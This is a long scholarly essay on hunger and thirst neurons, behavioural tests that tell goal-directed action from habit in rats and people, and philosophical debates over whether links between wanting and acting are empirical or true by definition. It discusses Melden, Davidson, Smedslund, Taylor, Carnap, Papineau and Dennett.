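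AgRP neurons do not behave quite as drive theorists would have expected. In 2015 Yiming Chen and colleagues recorded from these cells in hungry mice and found that their activity fell within seconds when the mice detected food, before they had eaten any, and that tastier food had a larger effect. If hunger were simply the present activity of these cells, mice would stop being hungry just as they started to eat. In 2016 Chen's group found that stimulating the neurons briefly before food became available was enough to make mice eat avidly for tens of minutes afterwards. The cells apparently start a longer-lasting state, which other parts of the brain must maintain.

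Thirst neurons come closer to the common state in Miller's diagram. In 2016, Christopher Zimmerman and colleagues reported on cells in the subfornical organ, a small structure that monitors the blood. Lack of water, salt injections and eating all activate these cells, so all of Miller's treatments converge on them. But drinking quiets the cells long before the water changes the composition of the blood, and eating activates them before the food changes it. Their activity seems to reflect both the body's current need for water and a forecast of that need. This may also be why the rats that Verplanck and Hayes observed drank so much with dry food.

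Neuroscientists have confirmed that bodily needs produce inner states with wide effects on behaviour, and have located some of the cells responsible. Drive theorists were less successful in claiming that all of those effects come from a single quantity, which rises with need and falls only as the animal satisfies that need.

They may have been partly right that needs are unpleasant. In 2015 Nicholas Betley and colleagues found that mice avoided flavours and places they had experienced while researchers stimulated their AgRP neurons, and preferred those they had experienced while researchers silenced them. Stimulating thirst neurons also taught mice to avoid things. Betley's group concluded that animals learn to seek food and water partly because getting them turns off an unpleasant signal, which is close to Miller's hypothesis. In a study of another group of thirst neurons, mice drank when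 the cells were active but also worked to turn the stimulation off.

Berridge doubts that the unpleasantness is what makes the animals eat or drink. He notes that other researchers have found mice willing to work to turn their AgRP neurons *on*, and suggests that the aversion may come from unnaturally strong stimulation. He thinks later studies of thirst neurons may also separate drinking from aversion. Coons's rats would work for a weak current only when there was food to eat, so another possibility is that hunger is unpleasant without food but attractive when food is available. Researchers could test this by stimulating the same cells at the same strength with and without food, and measuring whether the mouse tries to turn the stimulation on or off.

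## Behavioural tests for acting towards a goal

A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food pellets and wants them. It may also press out of what psychologists call habit. According to Thorndike's law of effect, the pellets it earned earlier strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so the rat now presses whenever it sees the lever, without expecting anything from it. A rat with a goal and a rat with a habit could be equally hungry, press equally fast and earn equally many pellets.

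Moving towards food is also weak evidence that an animal is acting towards a goal. In the 1980s Wayne Hershberger built an apparatus in which a food bowl retreated from a chick twice as fast as the chick approached it, and came closer when the chick backed away. To eat, the chick had to walk away from the food. The chicks kept chasing the bowl and got food only about 30% of the time.

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend two criteria they had proposed in 1990. An animal acts to get an outcome only if its action depends on a belief that the action causes the outcome and on a current desire for that outcome. Dickinson and Pérez, in *Actions and Habits*, call these the belief criterion and the desire criterion. The animal must also combine the belief and the desire rationally, for example by pressing a lever because it believes that pressing brings pellets and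 it wants pellets.

A rat's beliefs and desires are as unobservable as its hunger. Experiments give the criteria empirical content by changing either the supposed belief or the supposed desire, holding the other constant, and checking whether the action changes.

### Poisoning one of two foods

Outcome devaluation is the test for desire. The experimenter lowers the value of a reward without letting the animal perform the action that used to earn it, and then tests whether the animal performs that action less. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used two foods:

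1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind that arrived whatever they did.
2. The experimenters taught one group to avoid the food it had worked for, by making the rats ill with lithium chloride after they ate it. They taught the control group to avoid the free food instead.
3. Both groups could press the lever again, but no food arrived.
4. Finally, the rats could earn food again, so that the experimenters could compare the strength of the two aversions.

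In the test without food, rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. The last step confirmed that the aversions were about equally strong.

The control group is important because illness might make any rat weak or wary. Both groups had been ill and now avoided a familiar food, so these effects should have been the same in each. The groups differed in whether the food they avoided was the one they had earned by pressing. In one experiment, the rats received the two foods on separate days. In another, the foods alternated within every session, and the result was the same.

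According to the law of effect, pellets strengthen the habit of pressing, but the rat does not need to store anything about the pellets themselves. Poisoning them later should therefore make no difference until a press produces one. This is why the test has to take place without food:

| What controls pressing | Test without food | Test with food |
|---|---|---|
| Habit alone | Both groups press equally | Rats that dislike the earned food soon press less |
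| Belief about the food and desire for it | Rats that dislike the earned food press less | Rats that dislike the earned food press less |

Pellets are withheld during the test because otherwise a rat with only a habit would press, get a pellet that now disgusted it, and press less afterwards. Pressing fades in both groups when no food arrives, so the evidence for a desire is the difference in pressing between the groups.

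### Weakening the link between action and reward

A rat might pass the devaluation test without believing that pressing causes pellets. The lever is always nearby when the earned food arrives, so the rat may come to treat it as a signal for that food and approach it, pressing it in the process. Once the food disgusts the rat, the lever would become less attractive too, so the rat would press it less. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* reports that devaluation also affects how often rats poke their noses into the place where food arrives, a behaviour that looks like simple approach.

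To test the belief, experimenters keep the food as attractive as before but change the effect of pressing. Suppose a rat has a 0.1 chance of getting a pellet in any second in which it presses, and no chance otherwise. The experimenter then adds free pellets, also with a chance of 0.1, in every second without a press. Pressing still produces pellets as often as before, but it no longer raises the rat's chance of getting one. A rat that presses because it believes pressing gets it more pellets should slow down. Researchers call this test contingency degradation, and animals typically do slow down in it, according to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*.

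Free food could also make a rat respond less by filling it up or by rewarding it for doing something else. *Controlling one's world*, a study of marmosets, addressed this by using two juices. The monkeys learned one action for each juice. On some days they also received free juice, either the kind they were working for or the other kind. Both kinds quench thirst and distract the monkey, but only free juice of the same kind makes the action pointless. The marmosets responded less when the free juice matched the juice they were earning, which met the researchers' criterion for acting towards a goal.

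Experimenters can also test whether a belief is involved by changing the facts it would be about. *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior* swapped the foods that two levers produced and then repeated the devaluation test. A rat can pass this second test only if it uses what it learned most recently about each lever.

The tests for belief and desire can give different results for the same animal. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* describes an experiment in which some rats received MK-801, a drug that interferes with memory, when their memory of lever pressing was reactivated. Afterwards these rats still responded to changes in the value of the food but were less sensitive to changes in the link between pressing and food. Rats that received salt water instead passed both tests. The drugged rats may have been approaching the lever as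 a signal for food, which is why Heyes and Dickinson require a belief as well as a desire.

### When practice turns an action into a habit

Rats with moderate training press a lever less for a devalued food, but after long training they often keep pressing. The lever, the movement and the food are the same in both cases. The devaluation test is more credible because it can classify one action as goal-directed and another as not, even when the two look alike.

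Dickinson argued in 1985 that a rat forms a habit when it stops experiencing a connection between how much it presses a lever and how much it eats, and not because of the amount of practice itself. Early in training, a rat may press 5 times a minute on one day and 15 times on the next, and get more pellets on the busier day. After weeks of practice it presses steadily, so it no longer experiences that connection. If this explanation is right, a rat should also form a habit quickly when the experimenter arranges for extra pressing to earn little extra food. Dickinson found that even limited training of this kind does favour habits.

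An action can also be partly goal-directed and partly habitual. In the early devaluation experiments, some pressing persisted after the food had lost its value, and Dickinson and his colleagues suspected that this remainder was habitual. Dickinson and Pérez hold that a goal-directed system and a habit system work in parallel and that their effects add up. So if a rat presses 60 times after devaluation and a control rat presses 100 times, the first rat's pressing may be partly goal-directed and partly habitual.

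Researchers have had much more trouble producing habits in people through practice. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported a success with 31 people, who learned to press keys for two snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough of it. People who had practised for three days were less likely to stop pressing for that snack than people who had practised for one day.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then failed in five experiments to produce stronger habits through longer practice. Two of the five were attempts to repeat Tricomi's result. In another, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. One group had 6 training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that this wrist would receive no more shocks.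 A student with a strong habit should have kept pressing the pedal for the safe wrist, but the students with 99 trials did not do this more than the students with 6. Four laboratories later ran a joint experiment, with methods fixed in advance, and also found no overall effect of training on habits.

These failures do not show that people lack habits, since ninety-nine trials may be too few to form one, and people who hear that a wrist is safe can remind themselves not to press. But they make it risky to assume that the rat results carry over to people. A failed devaluation test is also hard to interpret. De Wit and colleagues point out that a person may fail because habits are unusually strong or because goal-directed control is weak, and they favour the second explanation for people with compulsive disorders. *Kicking the habit* (2018) also reports that, in one widely used test, people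 whose responses had seemed habitual knew about outcomes that could have been guiding them.

If "habit" just means "any action that fails the devaluation test", calling an action a habit does not explain why it failed. To give the explanation content, researchers need a separate sign of habit, such as evidence that a particular stimulus triggers the action.

### Learning what a food is worth

An animal can also fail the devaluation test because it does not yet know that the food has lost its value. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water and then became ill once. In a later test without sugar water, rats that had tasted it again after the illness pressed less, while the others pressed as much as before. The rats apparently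 had to taste the sugar water again to learn that they now disliked it, a process researchers call incentive learning.

Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. One day he ate watermelon and later drank too much wine and vomited. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon, and started to feel sick only when he got close to the stalls.

The same thing happens when an animal's needs change. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, trained rats to press a lever for a flavoured drink while water was freely available. They then tested the rats with the lever no longer delivering the drink, some of them after 22½ hours without water. Thirst increased pressing only in rats that had already drunk the flavoured drink while thirsty. The other thirsty rats pressed about as much as rats that were not thirsty,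 although Hull's general drive should have made them press more. When the lever delivered the drink again, both thirsty groups pressed much more than the rats that were not thirsty, so even the thirsty rats without that earlier experience wanted the drink once they could get it.

In a further experiment the rats learned to press one lever for sucrose and another for maltodextrin, a starchy drink. They had previously drunk one of these while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When they were thirsty and could choose between the levers, they favoured the one that had produced the drink they had previously drunk while thirsty. The box was equally associated with both drinks, so general excitement about being there cannot explain the preference.

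Robert Rescorla's results seemed to contradict incentive learning. After a single illness, his rats worked less for a food even though they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues thought the difference might lie in how close the action was to the reward. In their earlier experiments, the rats had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the reward. Rescorla's rats had no panel to push, so pressing the lever was their last step before the reward.

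Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. In a single session with sugar water as the reward, all the rats performed each action about 5 to 7 times a minute. Immediately afterwards, half of them received lithium chloride, which made them ill. The others received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. The next day, without any reward, the two groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats that had become ill immediately performed the second action less. In another experiment, all the rats became ill immediately, and some then tasted the sugar water again. Tasting it again reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second.

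When the experimenters made sugar water available again, rats with an aversion to it soon cut back on both actions. A test with reward would therefore have hidden the difference between them.

These results may explain why the salt-deprived rats that Berridge describes seemed to break the rule by jumping on the lever before they had tasted the salty water in their new state. Touching the lever earned them nothing; it was only a signal that the salt water had always followed within seconds. Rats may not need to relearn the value of something about to happen, even if they need to relearn the value of something several steps away. An experimenter could check this by making rats perform two actions, one after the other, to get salt water. Lack of sodium should immediately increase the second action but not the first.

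If this explanation is right, the salt-deprived rats looked as if they had a goal but did not meet the belief criterion. They were not acting from a fixed habit either, so behaviour that fails the test for a goal is not always a habit.

### Whether the criteria are too strict

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected in 1995 that these criteria take too little account of how animals evolved and live in nature. Food in the wild does not usually retreat when a chick runs towards it. Allen and Bekoff suggested that Hershberger's chicks might reasonably have kept believing that they could get food by approaching it, since chasing the bowl still coincided with food about 30% of the time.

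Heyes and Dickinson replied with data from a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal predicted food. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked at the signal. At first the pigeon kept pecking and got nothing, so the signal stopped predicting food and the pigeon stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but it started pecking again.

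This is strong evidence that the pigeon's pecking was not a rational way to get food. It is weaker evidence about the chicks, because a steady success rate of 30% might have a different explanation. We would need to know whether their chasing followed a similar cycle.

Allen and Bekoff also argued that an animal could have beliefs or other mental representations that do not lead to rational action. For example, a bee might have a map of its surroundings, or a predator an image of the prey it is searching for. Heyes and Dickinson accepted that such states could cause behaviour, but asked how anyone could distinguish that behaviour from the effects of states that represent nothing. Evolution can make a simple reaction suit an animal's usual surroundings so well that it looks intelligent. Experimenters therefore have to create unusual situations in which the reaction and a belief would lead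 to different behaviour.

A more general objection was that no single experiment can refute a claim about beliefs, because we can always change one of our other assumptions. Heyes and Dickinson agreed, and gave an example from Dickinson's work. Rats that had learned to work for sugar water while hungry did not work harder for it when thirsty unless they had previously drunk it while thirsty. A researcher who did not know about incentive learning would have wrongly concluded that the rats had no goal. But Heyes and Dickinson thought the opposite mistake was more common. People find it so natural to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires that they are tempted to do so even for sunflowers turning towards the sun.

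Allen (1995), in *Intentionality*, gave a better argument against using the tests as a definition. Before chemists understood atoms, they recognised gold by its colour, density and hardness. If they had defined gold by these properties, they could not have discovered that a different substance had the same properties, or that gold came in another form. Allen thought researchers should likewise start with a rough idea of beliefs and desires and revise it as they compare species.

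Researchers can keep the belief and desire criteria despite this argument if they use them as reduction sentences, which leave open whether an untested bee has goals. Passing both tests is good evidence that an animal has a goal, while failing is weak evidence that it doesn't unless the experimenters have checked that the animal noticed the change. But Heyes and Dickinson are right that defenders of animal goals have to say what result would change their minds.

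### Neurons that track progress to a goal

Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, trained mice to visit four places in a maze in a repeating order, with a reward at each. They changed the places many times but kept the rule. On the first trial of a new task, the mice could already head back to the first place after finding the fourth. They could not have practised that route as part of the new task, so a fixed chain of movements does not explain it.

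Most of the neurons the researchers recorded in the medial frontal cortex fired most at a particular stage of the journey from one reward to the next. For example, a cell might fire halfway through the journey, whether it was long or short. Some also fired at a fixed point in the task after a particular step, such as a visit to one of the places. The researchers concluded that these cells together held the sequence of steps to come.

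A cell that fires halfway to every reward does not indicate which place the mouse is heading for. It could also fire this way during a habit, since a practised routine has a halfway point too. The cells that track particular steps are better evidence that the mouse stores where to go next. But neither finding shows that the mouse goes there because it wants the reward. Experimenters could test this by devaluing the reward at one of the four places and then testing the mice without any rewards. If the mice follow the stored sequence because they currently want the rewards, they should start to skip that place, and the neural activity that precedes a visit should change before they reach it.

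### What "goal" rules out

Suppose a psychologist says a rat presses a lever in order to get sugar pellets. On Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, the rat should then press less after the pellets have made it ill and it has tasted them again. It should also press less if pellets arrive equally often without pressing. If the psychologist has done only the first test, devaluation, the claim is still a prediction about the second, and the rats that received MK-801 show that such a prediction can fail.

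The tests are less good at showing exactly what the goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that heads for some cheese wants that particular piece, any cheese, to stop being hungry, or to claim the cheese now and eat it later. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because any goal can be described in more detail.

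Experiments can rule out some descriptions of an animal's goal. Rats that have eaten their fill of one food work less for it than for another food, so their goal cannot just be to eat something. Other descriptions remain open until someone finds a way to separate them. For example, a rat that presses a lever for sugar pellets may want the sweetness or the calories. An experimenter could let it drink its fill of a calorie-free sweet liquid, then see whether it pressed less in a test where pressing delivers no pellets. If it did, sweetness was at least part of what it wanted.

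## Whether statements linking goals to actions are true by definition

Suppose a rat keeps pressing a lever for pellets that now disgust it. Psychologists may conclude that it is pressing out of habit, or that it has not yet learned that it dislikes the pellets. Nobody concludes that the rat wanted to avoid pellets, believed that pressing would produce them, was free to stop, and pressed anyway. Researchers interpret their results using the principle that an agent does what it believes will achieve its goal, so the results never count against the principle. This may be because the principle is very well confirmed, or because it is true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried", and no experiment could test it.

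### The logical connection argument

Peters (1958), in *The Concept of Motivation*, compared people in society to chess players. We explain a chess move by the rules and by what the player hopes to gain. A law about muscles would not identify which events count as a given move, because a player can make the same move by hand or by post. If we ask why Jones crossed the road, "to buy tobacco" is usually a complete answer. Peters thought causes were relevant mainly when something goes wrong, as when a player's hand shakes and knocks over a bishop. He criticised drive theorists for offering causes when people wanted reasons.

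Melden (1961), in *Free Action*, went further and argued that the connection between desire and action is logical and not causal. The argument has two premises:

1. If a want causes an action, we must be able to describe the want without mentioning the action or the thing wanted.
2. We can describe a want only by saying what it is a want for.
3. So wants do not cause actions.

The requirement that a cause be describable without mentioning its effect comes from David Hume's view that we learn from experience, not logic, what causes what. We can describe a spark without mentioning explosions, and then discover that sparks make petrol vapour explode. The argument that wants have no such description is that if we took "for food" away from a desire for food, perhaps a feeling of tension would remain, but nothing about a tension connects it with food rather than sleep. Melden made the same objection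 to physiological drives. He argued that bodily events are "blind", in the sense that a physiologist can describe them completely without mentioning anything the animal wants, so they cannot be desires.

Melden also argued that an inner event could at most explain a bodily movement. Such an event might explain why a driver's arm went up, but not why he signalled, because signalling depends on the rules of the road as well as the arm's movement.

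The argument allows that a person can want food and not get it. Melden's examples include a hungry man who is tied up, one who is fasting on doctor's orders, and one who has no money and does not want to steal. The logical connection is therefore between wanting something and trying to get it when nothing stands in the way. Nobody can list in advance everything that might stand in the way, so when a hungry man ignores food, an observer can usually cite some obstacle to explain it.

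### Davidson's reply

According to the Notre Dame lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, this was the most prominent argument of its time against causal theories of action. Donald Davidson replied in 1963 that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causal connections hold between events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but the fire still had a cause. Calling an injury a burn describes it by its cause, but heat can still have caused it. So the premise that a cause must be describable without mentioning its effect is false if it means that every description of the cause must leave out the effect.

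Melden could reply that a cause needs only *some* independent description. Davidson could accept this, since he thought a law covers every case of cause and effect, though perhaps only when we describe the events in neurological or physical terms. But he would then deny that we can describe a want only by what is wanted. A desire for food might also be a pattern of brain activity, which a physiologist could describe without mentioning food. The argument fails on either reading, though a different premise is false on each.

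Davidson's own argument uses the case of a man who poisons Charles, who is dying in pain. The man wants to spare Charles the pain, and he also wants him out of the way. Each want gives him a reason for the poisoning, but he may have acted on only one of them. Davidson argued that the want he acted on is the one that caused the poisoning. The man may sincerely name the wrong want, so a claim about his reason is not true by definition. The abstract of *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with making the causal view dominant again.

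However, a want and a belief can cause a movement without making it intentional. In a later example, Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that letting go would do it. This want and belief unnerve him so much that he lets go by accident. For an action to be intentional, the want and belief must cause it in the right way, and philosophers have found it hard to say what that way is.

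Davidson's reply also leaves open whether the general principle that people do what they believe will get them what they want rules anything out. He thought that a particular want may cause a particular action, but he did not believe that anyone could refine this principle into a law that would allow accurate predictions. Similarly, a hurricane that the *Times* reports on page 5 may cause a catastrophe that the *Tribune* reports on page 13, but no law connects events on page 5 with events on page 13.

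### Smedslund's theorems

The Norwegian psychologist Jan Smedslund argued that many general statements in psychology rule out nothing. He developed a system of definitions, axioms and theorems, which he called "psychologic", to set out what people already know from understanding ordinary words. One theorem is that a person becomes surprised if and only if they experience something unexpected.

A friend might deny this theorem by saying that her train came exactly when she expected it to, that nothing about it was unexpected, and that its arrival surprised her. We would ask what she meant rather than conclude that she had found an exception to a law. She might answer that she had half expected a delay, or that the noise of the train made her jump. Neither answer would refute the theorem, because if she had half expected a delay, the arrival was partly unexpected, and if she only jumped at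 the noise, she was startled rather than surprised.

Smedslund called studies that test statements that are true by definition "pseudoempirical". If an experiment found that unexpected events did not surprise people, the researchers would conclude that the participants had misunderstood the question or had expected the events after all. In 1978 he made this objection to Albert Bandura's theory of self-efficacy, which holds that people's confidence that they can do something affects whether they try it. It is hard to make sense of someone who wants to do something, is sure she can, has no reason against it, and does not try.

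*It Ain't Necessarily So*, a published reply, points out that common-sense psychology also contains statements about particular people. "He cold-shouldered John because of his jealousy" is hardly a necessary truth, and the critic assumes that Smedslund did not mean to include such statements. Davidson's poisoner could get this kind of claim wrong. Smedslund can accept the point because his theorems are general.

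Another reply is that a theorem can become an empirical claim when researchers replace an ordinary word with a measurement. Karl Halvor Teigen criticised Smedslund in *Smedslund the illusionist* (1999). In 2003 he and Gideon Keren reported that improbable events are not always surprising, and that one of two equally improbable events may surprise people more than the other. They proposed that surprise depends on how strongly an event contrasts with what people expected. For example, a particular lottery number is very unlikely to win, but few people are surprised when it does. Smedslund could correctly answer that "improbable" does not mean "unexpected", but psychologists could not have learned how surprise is related to probability by thinking about the word "surprise".

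Smedslund (1990), in *What is psychologic?*, considered four further objections: that the meanings of words depend on context, that people will always dispute them, that words apply to typical cases rather than by strict definition, and that other cultures may lack the same concepts. He still concluded that empirical psychology remains a pseudoscience without psychologic. Discover's *Can Psychology Be an Empirical Science?* suggests laws relating physical stimuli to perception as a counterexample, but allows that Smedslund might count them as laws about the sense organs. That reply would not apply to the finding that rats work less for a food after it has made them ill, which is about behaviour. Nobody could have derived this finding from the meaning of "want", and some rats do not work less for the food until they taste it again.

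Smedslund's criticism is strongest when a study measures both sides of a theorem with nearly the same question. If people who say they want to exercise also say they intend to try, researchers have mostly learned that the participants understand the words. The criticism is much weaker when the measures are independent. A set of theorems can have empirical content once researchers add separate ways of finding out what someone wants and believes, just as two reduction sentences can together imply a law even when neither has empirical content on its own.

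### Taylor's law of goals

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor agreed that the connection between wanting and acting is not just something people have observed. But he thought it was an empirical question whether the behaviour of animals or people has the kind of explanation that talk of wanting implies. To explain behaviour by a goal is to claim that it follows a law of this form:

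Whenever act B is required to reach goal G, B occurs.

Whether B is required for G depends on the present situation, and an observer can establish it before the animal moves, so the explanation does not treat a future event, reaching the goal, as the cause of the act. Suppose a rat has always turned left at a junction to reach food. The experimenter blocks the left path and lets the rat learn that only the right path now leads to food. A law that connects the sight of the junction with turning left predicts another left turn, while the law about the goal predicts a right turn. In Hershberger's experiment, the chicks had to walk away from the bowl to get food, but they chased the bowl instead, so if their goal was to eat, they did not follow Taylor's law.

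Someone could rescue Taylor's law by saying that the chicks *believed* they had to chase the bowl. We do need to mention beliefs, because we can't expect an animal to do what is required if it has no way of knowing what that is. But if we infer the belief only from the chasing, the law rules out nothing. Heyes and Dickinson's test for belief provides the independent check the law needs.

Taylor also made a claim that is harder to test, that behaviour is fundamentally purposive only if no deeper mechanical laws explain it. A homing missile fails this condition because, although it turns whenever turning is required to hit its target, engineers can explain every turn by its sensors and motors. The physiologist Denis Noble objected in 1967 that whenever B is required for G, the animal and its surroundings are also in some physical state, so we could list all these states and replace the law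 about goals with a law that B follows any state on the list. A defender of Taylor can reply that we can use the law about goals, but not the list, to predict what the animal will do in a new situation.

Most neuroscientists expect to find mechanisms that explain why an animal does what its goal requires. If they do find them, Taylor was wrong about which laws are fundamental. But the law about goals would still be true of the animal and rule out a left turn when only the right-hand path leads to food.

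### Carnap's division

Melden and Smedslund pointed to statements about wants that seem true by definition, and Taylor to predictions that could fail. In a 1959 lecture in Santa Barbara, Carnap presented a way to separate the part of a theory that is true by definition from the part that could be false. *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'* (Psillos, 2000) publishes the lecture with an introduction. Hempel had almost persuaded Carnap that no such separation was possible, because a theory's postulates both give its terms meaning and describe the world. Carnap's solution used the Ramsey sentence, which he thought he had invented until he read Hempel's essay on the theoretician's dilemma.

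Write T for the whole theory and R for its Ramsey sentence. Carnap replaced T with two statements:

R

R → T

R contains the factual claim that there are properties related to one another, and to what we observe, in the way the theory describes. R → T only fixes meanings. It states that if there are such properties, the theory's terms refer to them. Together, R and R → T are equivalent to T. They imply T, and T implies both of them, since it implies R and any conditional that ends in T.

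To apply this to goals, let L mean that a rat presses the lever in a test without food, B that it believes pressing brings pellets, and G that it has getting pellets as a goal. In this test, the principle that an agent does what it believes will achieve its goal becomes

Lx ↔ (Bx & Gx)

or "a rat presses if and only if it has both the belief and the goal". The Ramsey sentence of this principle states that there are two properties such that a rat presses if and only if it has both. This is true whatever the rats do, because both properties could simply be "presses the lever". The principle has no factual content by itself, so Melden and Smedslund were right about it.

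Now add three claims about how a rat comes to have the belief and how it gains or loses the goal. Let P mean that pressing has produced pellets for the rat in the past, H that it is hungry and pellets have never made it ill, and D that pellets have made it ill and it has tasted them again since:

Px → Bx, Hx → Gx, Dx → ¬Gx

where ¬ means "not". The Ramsey sentence of the larger theory is

∃β ∃γ ∀x [(Px → βx) & (Hx → γx) & (Dx → ¬γx) & (Lx ↔ (βx & γx))]

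This sentence can be false. If a rat has the history P and is in condition H, it must have both properties, so it must press. If a rat is in condition D, it lacks the property γ, so it must not press. Either prediction could fail. (Real experimenters predict less pressing rather than none, which would make the formulas longer.)

The remaining part is a conditional: if there are two properties related in this way, then believing that pressing brings pellets and having pellets as a goal are two such properties. No observation of a rat's behavior could refute this, because if the predictions fail, there are no such properties, and a conditional with a false "if" part is true. Carnap confirmed that the conditional has no factual content by showing that its own Ramsey sentence is a truth of logic.

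When a rat in condition D presses anyway, a psychologist may say that it must still have the goal. The division shows that he is then keeping the principle that connects goals with actions and giving up the claim that illness and tasting remove the goal. His new theory has a different Ramsey sentence, with less factual content. If he does this after every failed prediction, he will eventually have only the principle left.

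Quine and Hempel admired the method but saw little point in it, because scientists may revise any part of a theory when evidence goes against it. Carnap had never claimed that statements true by definition were safe from revision. He thought that replacing a theory with a radically different one also changed its language, and that one could then divide the new theory in the same way.

A more serious difficulty is that R can be true while T is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that on the standard account of truth, the conditional "if R, then T" is then false, so it cannot be true by definition. Suppose a physiologist already uses "goal" for a certain brain state. Some other pair of properties might make the Ramsey sentence true even though this brain state has nothing to do with pressing. Carnap's division therefore works only for someone who lets the theory alone determine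 what "goal" refers to.

### Where the definition ends

Carnap's method separates facts from definitions only after we have decided which claims belong to the theory. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that often nothing determines which claims help define a term, and that this usually does no harm. He sorts the accepted claims about a thing into those that definitely help define the term for it, those that definitely do not, and those that perhaps do. If exactly one thing satisfies all the claims in the first group, and it also satisfies all those in the third, the term refers to that thing whichever claims from the third group we include in the definition.

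The definite part of the definition of "goal" presumably includes the claim that a goal leads an agent to do what it believes will bring the goal about. It doesn't include the claim that rats like sugar, which is just a fact about rats. It is less clear whether a goal has to be a separate inner state that can stay the same while the agent's beliefs change. We need to decide this only if some animal acts in the right way without such a state. In that case, nothing in our past use of the word determines whether the animal has a goal. Papineau discusses the same problem for "belief", since some models of the mind seem to imply that nothing in the brain has the internal structure that people expect beliefs to have.

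When this happens, scientists have to make the definition more precise, and Papineau doubts that any fact makes one choice right. People once thought that heat and electricity were both fluids, and they called the heat fluid "caloric". Neither is a fluid, yet we now say that caloric does not exist and that electricity does. He suspects that this difference depended more on whether the scientists wanted to break with their predecessors than on the facts.

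The underlying facts are the same whichever choice we make. Without using the word "goal", we can still report the facts about an animal that passes the tests for belief and desire but has no separate goal state. Papineau also suggests finding out how people use a term by asking them in advance what they would say if one of their assumptions turned out to be false. The assumption is part of their definition of "goal" if they would say that there are no goals, but not if they would say only that they had been wrong about goals.

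### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett thought that behaviour alone could be enough for a system to have goals. We take what he called the intentional stance when we treat a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to find out, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. We then predict that it will do what those beliefs and wants make reasonable. Dennett's early example was a chess computer, whose moves hardly anyone can predict from its circuits, but which a good player can often predict by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. On his view, a system that we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires in the full sense.

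This seems to make goals far too common, since we could predict that a lectern will stay where it is because it wants to. Dennett answered that attributing a desire to the lectern gives us no predictions we did not already have, whereas attributing desires to people gives us a great many. If a woman hears on the telephone that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner, she can predict that two people will soon arrive in a car, perhaps with a bottle of wine, without knowing anything about the state of their brains or the route they will take.

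Sober notes that many philosophers took Dennett to be denying that mental states are real, a reading Dennett rejected, while scientists who study animals simply used some of his distinctions. Dennett explained his position in "Real Patterns" (1991) with pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Each picture began as a row of regular bars, to which he added a different amount of random error. If 1% of the dots are wrong, we can describe the picture by giving the rule for the bars and listing nine exceptions. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes 10 binary digits, so the list needs about 90 digits, while a description of every dot needs 900. The pattern is real because it allows a shorter description, whether or not anyone notices it. When each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, no bars remain and the rule doesn't shorten the description.

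According to Dennett, goals are real in the same way. "She is going to the airport to meet her sister" replaces an enormous list of movements and predicts later ones, with some errors. The attribution has empirical content because her behaviour might have had no such pattern.

Ned Block gave the best-known reason to think that successful prediction is not enough. In 1981 he imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and just looks up the next line. We can imagine an animal that likewise looks up a sensible action for every possible history. It would pass any behavioural test within the length of its table, but nothing in it would correspond to wanting food. A follower of Dennett can answer that no such animal could exist. Even if it could distinguish only ten situations at each step, a table for twenty steps would need 10²⁰ entries for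 the last step alone. This is a good reason to trust behavioural tests in practice, but it does not show that having a goal consists only in passing them. Anyone who agrees with Davidson that a goal must be among the causes of an action will say that the imaginary animal has no goal.

### When two attributions predict equally well

Two attributions may fit everything an animal has done so far and still predict different behavior next. "The rat wants pellets" and "the rat has a habit of pressing" predict the same pressing until the pellets are devalued. Beliefs and desires can also compensate for each other. Suppose a rat's effort depends on how likely it thinks it is to get a pellet, multiplied by how much it values one. A rat that values a pellet at 10 and thinks pressing works half the time (0.5 × 10 = 5) will work as hard as a rat that values it at 5 and thinks pressing always works (1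 × 5 = 5). An experimenter could distinguish them by offering pellets in a bowl, so that both are certain of getting them, and measuring how much shock each will tolerate to reach the bowl.

Attributions can also differ slightly in how well they fit. Sober compares a model in which a chimpanzee handing out food cares only about its own meal with one in which it also cares a little about its neighbour's. As with the models of what chimpanzees believe, the simpler model may have the better Akaike score after 100 choices and the more complex one after 1,000.

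Even on Dennett's view, an animal's goals have to be the pattern that is there to find, which we may miss when we have too little data, rather than whatever currently gives us the best predictions. Otherwise we would have to conclude, absurdly, that the chimpanzee began to care about its neighbour somewhere between the hundredth choice and the thousandth.

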